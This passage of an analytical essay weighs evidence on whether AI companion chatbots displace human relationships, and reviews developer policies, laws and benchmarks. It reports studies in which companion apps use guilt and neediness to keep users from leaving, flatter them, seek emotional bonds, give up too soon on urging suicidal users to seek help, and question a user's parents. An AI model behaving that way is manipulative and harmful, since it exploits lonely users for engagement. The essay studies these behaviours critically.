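If the effect depends on the user, it matters a lot whether Arthur really has no one. "No one to call" might mean that everyone he knew has died, that he and his son don't speak, or that he has a niece he doesn't want to bother. The companion could ask and, if there is a niece, help him write to her.

The surveys of Character.AI users and of older people in Guangzhou can't show whether a companion would make Arthur less lonely. But Bloom's argument doesn't depend on a lasting reduction in loneliness, because a pleasant evening is worth something to Arthur even if he is just as lonely the next morning.

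### Paternalism and the right to prefer AI

Adults can decide how to spend their evenings, and many would resent software that tried to improve their social lives. This objection applies to some norms more than others. A companion that stops using guilt to keep Daniel talking interferes with him less. Honest disagreement gives him information, and he can ignore a suggestion. A daily time limit overrides his decision, and the evidence of harm to adults is too weak to justify that. The case for limits is stronger for children, whose parents already make such decisions for them.

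Kirk and colleagues take a position in between. They suggest that systems could use "friction by design", obstacles that discourage people from relying on AI so much that their own abilities fade. They would also allow a companion to use reasoned persuasion to help a user change, if the user wants this. Even quite demanding friction isn't paternalistic if the user consents to it, just as it isn't paternalistic for a personal trainer to push a client who hired them to do so.

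Some people prefer AI company. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that companions could supplement, augment or replace human partnerships, and called for theories that don't always judge AI relationships against human ones. People are free to avoid human company altogether, so it would be strange to deny them an AI companion.

That freedom is a good reason not to take companions away from adults, but it doesn't entitle a company to create the preference by manipulation. Human friends also change what we want, and Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. They suggest that systems should help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection. One practical test is whether the company could openly tell users what its companion does and why. A companion that remembers your birthday because people like that would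 pass, but one that sounds hurt when you leave because that raises the company's revenue would fail.

### Redirection felt as rejection

A suggestion to talk to someone else can feel like outright rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that users have experienced scripted referrals and sudden refusals this way, and described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". Researchers quoted in UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* warn that reminding lonely or isolated users that a companion isn't human could make them more distressed.

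This is an argument for redirecting people better, and crisis conversations show that chatbots need to improve a lot. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending it ranged from 0.01 to 9.94.

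Chatbots that gave up sooner on urging users to seek help were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (the correlation with persistence was −0.80). The most persistent chatbot mostly repeated its advice. Chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those. Suicide prevention trainers teach the public to ask that question, and to connect the person with help instead of becoming their main source of support.

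Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be even when someone's life is at risk. For ordinary loneliness, a sensible rule would be to suggest once that the user talk to a person. If the user says no, the chatbot would ask what makes it hard and carry on talking, so that the user learns that declining doesn't end the conversation.

### The commercial pull of engagement

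Companion companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, all of which favour longer use. A developer who follows these norms may lose customers to one who doesn't, so companies are unlikely to adopt all the norms voluntarily.

Following some norms may be in a company's interest anyway. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes kept people talking out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. They also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. Flattery is a bigger problem because many people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so a company may gain customers from it without a backlash.

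The profit motive also matters for the philosophical defence of AI friendship. Munn and Weijers say that a con artist who befriends someone to exploit them isn't a true friend, even if their company is pleasant. A companion designed to keep its user paying, whether or not this is good for her, seems to fail the same test.

### Scoring the norms

Tests of companion behaviour can rest on an unstated answer to the displacement question. The benchmark *INTIMA* (2025) sorts chatbot replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. Encouraging people to seek support elsewhere counts as maintaining a boundary, but if companions supplement human contact, a model could do this too often. Presenting the chatbot as better than people, which the benchmark classes as reinforcing isolation, is bad whichever answer is right.

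In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations on topics ranging from learning to relationships. The models showed desirable behaviour in 69% of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53%. The researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about when affirmation becomes flattery, or when trying to keep someone engaged becomes manipulation.

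The table scores each norm from +2 (a clear benefit) to −2 (a clear harm), assuming a developer applies it to every adult user. The scores are rough judgements based on the evidence and arguments so far.

| Norm | If companions displace | If they supplement | If it depends on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept goodbyes without guilt or temptation | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Never claim to need or miss the user | +2 | +1 | +2 |
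| Disagree honestly and don't flatter | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Ask users whether they want suggestions about people | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Suggest a particular person once, when one could help | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Let a conversation end when its topic does | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Be warm | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Keep a stable character and a memory the user controls | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Infer who is isolated and adapt | −1 | −1 | +1 |
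| Steer lonely users towards people early, every time | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Limit daily use | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The first four norms work well under every answer, so developers can adopt them without waiting for better evidence. Suggesting a particular person and letting conversations end naturally are also safe, since at worst they make little difference.

The evidence on displacement matters most for warmth, memory, early steering and daily time limits, because each helps under one answer and harms under another. On these scores, early steering and daily time limits would be worthwhile only if displacement were more than twice as likely as supplementing, while warmth and memory would be worthwhile otherwise.

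## What do developers and laws now require, and does it work?

Several developers and governments now have rules about emotional dependence on chatbots, and a few of these rules mention users' relationships with other people. A rule can reduce displacement only if it addresses a cause of displacement, chatbots follow it, and users then spend more time with other people.

### What developers ask of their models

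OpenAI has one of the most explicit rules. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to support and respect users' real-world relationships. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced this wording in October 2025 and gave an example in which a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", then asks what makes talking to it easier.

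That is a good question, because Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots hardly ever ask what is stopping someone from seeking help. The rest of the reply is more doubtful because it assures the user that ChatGPT supplements human relationships. That point is in dispute, and the ChatGPT deactivation experiment suggests that ChatGPT displaces some human contact for the average regular user.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by the company's head of model behaviour, says that ChatGPT should be warm without trying to form a bond with the user. The essay also acknowledges that a model's behaviour depends partly on how design decisions generalise, sometimes in ways nobody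 intended, so a written rule is a poor guide to what users get.

The rules for 13- to 17-year-olds go further. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to encouraging offline relationships and taking extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay. OpenAI was also starting to use software that estimates users' ages. If the company is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teenage rules and lets adults prove their age.

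Anthropic takes a similar approach to redirection in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether the person has other good sources of support. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* adds that Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic said that Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection", but many people use general assistants for company anyway.

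Developers differ most over romance. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would soon allow sexually explicit conversations for verified adults, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Says No to 'Sexy Chatbots'*. He expected this to start in December, but the launch was delayed. Days after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called the trend towards erotic chatbots "very dangerous". Anthropic's usage policy bans erotic chat. Replika, which is for adults only, lets subscribers choose a romantic partner.

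These rules govern content. A ban on erotica does little about displacement, because a user could still spend five hours a day with a companion that produces none.

Microsoft also has a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which is mainly about keeping humans in control of superintelligence. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The draft therefore can't explain how Microsoft's chatbots treat lonely users today.

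Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, the strictest limit set by any of these companies. For adults, it uses lighter measures, such as a notice in each chat that the character isn't a real person and a notification after an hour on the platform.

### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to say that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content, and must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part.

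New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers adults as well as minors. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break.

China's rules on humanlike interactive AI, in force since 15 July 2026, came closest to addressing displacement directly, at least in draft. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 prohibited providers from making the replacement of social interaction a design goal. It also required them to let users leave easily, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and assess how dependent users were becoming. A ban on a design goal does not cover companions that displace human contact without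 their developers intending it.

The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Since August 2026, its AI Act has required companies to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A companion that makes someone feel guilty about leaving, so that they stay a few more minutes, would probably not meet that standard.

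The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they check companion chatbots for harm to children. The order was part of an inquiry and created no duty towards users. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are AI.

The table shows how much socialising a user would have lost by the time the first mid-conversation notice appears, assuming each minute of use displaces 0.11 minutes of socialising.

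| Rule | Who gets the notice | Appears after | Message | Socialising already lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Known minors | 3 hours | Take a break; this is AI | 20 minutes |
| New York's law | Everyone | 3 hours | This is not a human | 20 minutes |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Everyone | 2 hours | Take a break | 13 minutes |
| Character.AI's own notice | Adult users | 1 hour | You have been here an hour | 7 minutes |
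| GUARD Act, as introduced | Everyone | 30 minutes | This is AI | 3 minutes |

The three-hour reminders come too late for most users. Even a user who spent the whole of Character.AI's reported daily average, 80 minutes, in one sitting would never see one. By the time a reminder appears, a user could have lost more than half of the 35 minutes a day the average American spends socialising.

Disclosure addresses the risk of deception, not displacement. Most people who use ChatGPT or Replika already know that they are talking to software, and companions can displace relationships even when users know this. A notice might slightly reduce the risk that companions raise people's expectations of their friends, but only if it made users reflect that being patient takes a chatbot no effort, which the words "This is AI" don't explain.

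The procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts may save lives and can put someone in touch with a crisis worker, but they don't help a user who isn't suicidal but is seeing less of her friends.

### Assistants that aren't sold as companions

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) objects that SB 243 focuses on platforms designed for companionship, although people also come to rely on general assistants. But the law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service, so it could well apply to ChatGPT.

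As evidence, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites a month-long OpenAI study in which routine conversation with a general assistant shifted people's preferences towards AI support. If this is the OpenAI and MIT trial, "routine" is too broad, because almost all of the shift came from people assigned personal topics. The trial therefore supports concern about personal conversations with general assistants much more than concern about using them for practical tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

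The paper proposes two notices. One would tell new users that talking to AI may reduce their preference for human connection. The other would appear when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. The second is better timed, since it would come when a user might otherwise have turned to a friend. Unlike the break reminders, it addresses the need for company and the loss of occasions to ask for help. But it is harder to get right, because the software has to recognise when the conversation has shifted.

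China's draft duty to assess dependence faces the same difficulty. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested how well three AI models, GLM, Gemma and Kimi, could detect signs of unhealthy relationships with companions. When combined and given no examples to learn from, the models found only 44% of cases of distress after a conflict, though they raised no false alarms. Across all the models and ways of prompting them, the share found ranged from 33% to 78%. The test seems to have included only nine such cases, so these figures are rough. In one setting, GLM found every case of a user feeling less alone, which people probably state more directly than distress.

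A provider that acted only on clear signs would therefore bother few people needlessly but miss many of those it was looking for. A user who is slowly seeing less of her friends might show no sign of it in her chats.

### What companions do in practice

De Freitas and colleagues' study of 1,200 farewells is the best evidence on how companion apps handle goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, opening with a question or a casual remark, chatting with the app and then saying goodbye. Two people sorted the replies into six kinds of emotional manipulation, such as implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot or pressing the user with questions.

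PolyBuzz used such a tactic in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The 37% that the researchers report is the average for these five apps. The sixth, Flourish, never used one, so a chatbot can offer emotional support without making it hard to leave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and less popular ones might behave differently. A simulated user may also say goodbye more clearly than a real one, who often just stops typing.

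These tactics probably displace little socialising through the extra time they take. If a tempting question keeps someone for three more minutes every evening, they lose about 20 seconds of socialising, at a ratio of 0.11 minutes lost per minute of use. The tactics matter more when the user was about to leave for dinner with a friend, but participants in the study weren't asked what they would have done next.

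Some companions also interfere more directly with human relationships. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes companions that expressed needs of their own, so that users felt responsible for them. When one participant's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. A friend might say the same, but would probably know the parents or at least have heard about times when they were reasonable.

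The INTIMA benchmark put 368 prompts to four general assistants from 2025 (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) and found that all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The models that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested in 2026 also often failed to avoid harmful behaviour, though those tests covered much more than companionship.

OpenAI has its own test of emotional reliance, which contains more than 1,000 difficult conversations. It reported that an automated grader found the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the August version. This cut failures by 94%. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, they found 42% fewer failures. The two reductions have different baselines, but the gap between them is a reason not to read too much into the 97%.

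INTIMA and OpenAI can both be right because they count different things. INTIMA includes ordinary conversations in which a warm reply may do no harm, while OpenAI looks for replies that encourage an attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other about what makes a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time, so OpenAI's 97% figure shows mainly that the model follows OpenAI's definition.

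OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million at the time, show possible signs of heightened attachment. Displacement may be far more common, since the deactivation experiment found it in a group that mostly used AI for work. Few people in that group are likely to have shown signs of attachment, so a rule about emotional reliance would probably not cover most of them.

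### What happens to people's human contact

These scores measure what chatbots write. Whether the rules work depends on what users do afterwards, and there is little evidence about that, most of it indirect.

OpenAI says that its break reminders help keep time with ChatGPT "intentional and balanced", but it gives no figures on whether people who see them chat less or meet friends more. A similar measure on social media had little effect. According to documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, which NPR reported in 2024, TikTok found that a 60-minute limit for teenagers, which they could bypass by entering a passcode, reduced their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A chatbot's reminder might work better because conversations have natural pauses, unlike video feeds, or it might work worse because leaving a companion can feel rude.

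The 15-minute loneliness experiment partly tests whether disclosure works. People who knew they were chatting with an AI still became less lonely, so if companions displace friends by meeting people's need for company, disclosure is unlikely to prevent the displacement.

Rules against flattery and bond-seeking have better evidence behind them, because researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots with more or less of each. The results support limiting flattery because of its effect on relationship quality, but so far not because of any effect on how people spend their time. The case for limiting bond-seeking is weaker, because varying it made no detectable difference to social health.

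The closest test of encouraging users to contact other people is the trial of Flourish, the same app that never manipulated users when they said goodbye, but the trial did not establish whether students saw more of each other. It also tested a whole app, while OpenAI's rule adds a sentence or two to some of ChatGPT's replies.

Besides giving advice, a chatbot could introduce people to each other or take part in their conversations. OpenAI already offers group chats, in which several people talk with ChatGPT and with one another, but it hasn't said in its announcements whether those people then spend more time together. SpeakSoftly joins couples' arguments, though it may work less well for most couples than its trial suggests. Introductions look more promising. First-term students became less lonely when researchers paired them at random, and a companion app could easily pair its users the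 same way.

Limits for minors could in principle prevent every kind of displacement by stopping teenagers from using companions, but teenagers could get around Character.AI's limits or look for another bot. Human contact did increase in the deactivation experiment, but researchers paid adults to give up AI assistants altogether, which is a much stronger intervention than an age check on one app.

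| Duty | Route it addresses | Closest test on people | Effect on human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Time | TikTok's 60-minute limit | Not reported |
| Disclosure that this is AI | None directly | 15-minute loneliness experiment | Not measured |
| No manipulative goodbyes | Time | Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues | Not measured |
| No flattery | Higher expectations | Three-week sycophancy trial | No clear change in time; satisfaction higher |
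| No bond-seeking | Need for company met; limited attention and energy | Four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues | No detectable change in social health |
| Encouraging contact | Lost occasions; need for company met | Six-week Flourish trial | Not reported |
| Limits for minors | All of them | ChatGPT deactivation, in adults | More in-person interaction (0.18 SD) |

Companies could fill most of these gaps themselves. Suppose a company randomly assigned users to get either a break reminder after 30 minutes or no reminder, and the reminder cut use by 20 minutes a day. At a ratio of 0.11 minutes of socialising gained per minute of use cut, those users would gain only 2.2 minutes a day. If daily socialising has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the company would need about 5,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Few university researchers could afford such a trial. A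 company with millions of users would mainly have to ask some of them whom they had seen that day, but SB 243 doesn't require it to. The annual reports that California will collect from July 2027 are about suicide prevention.
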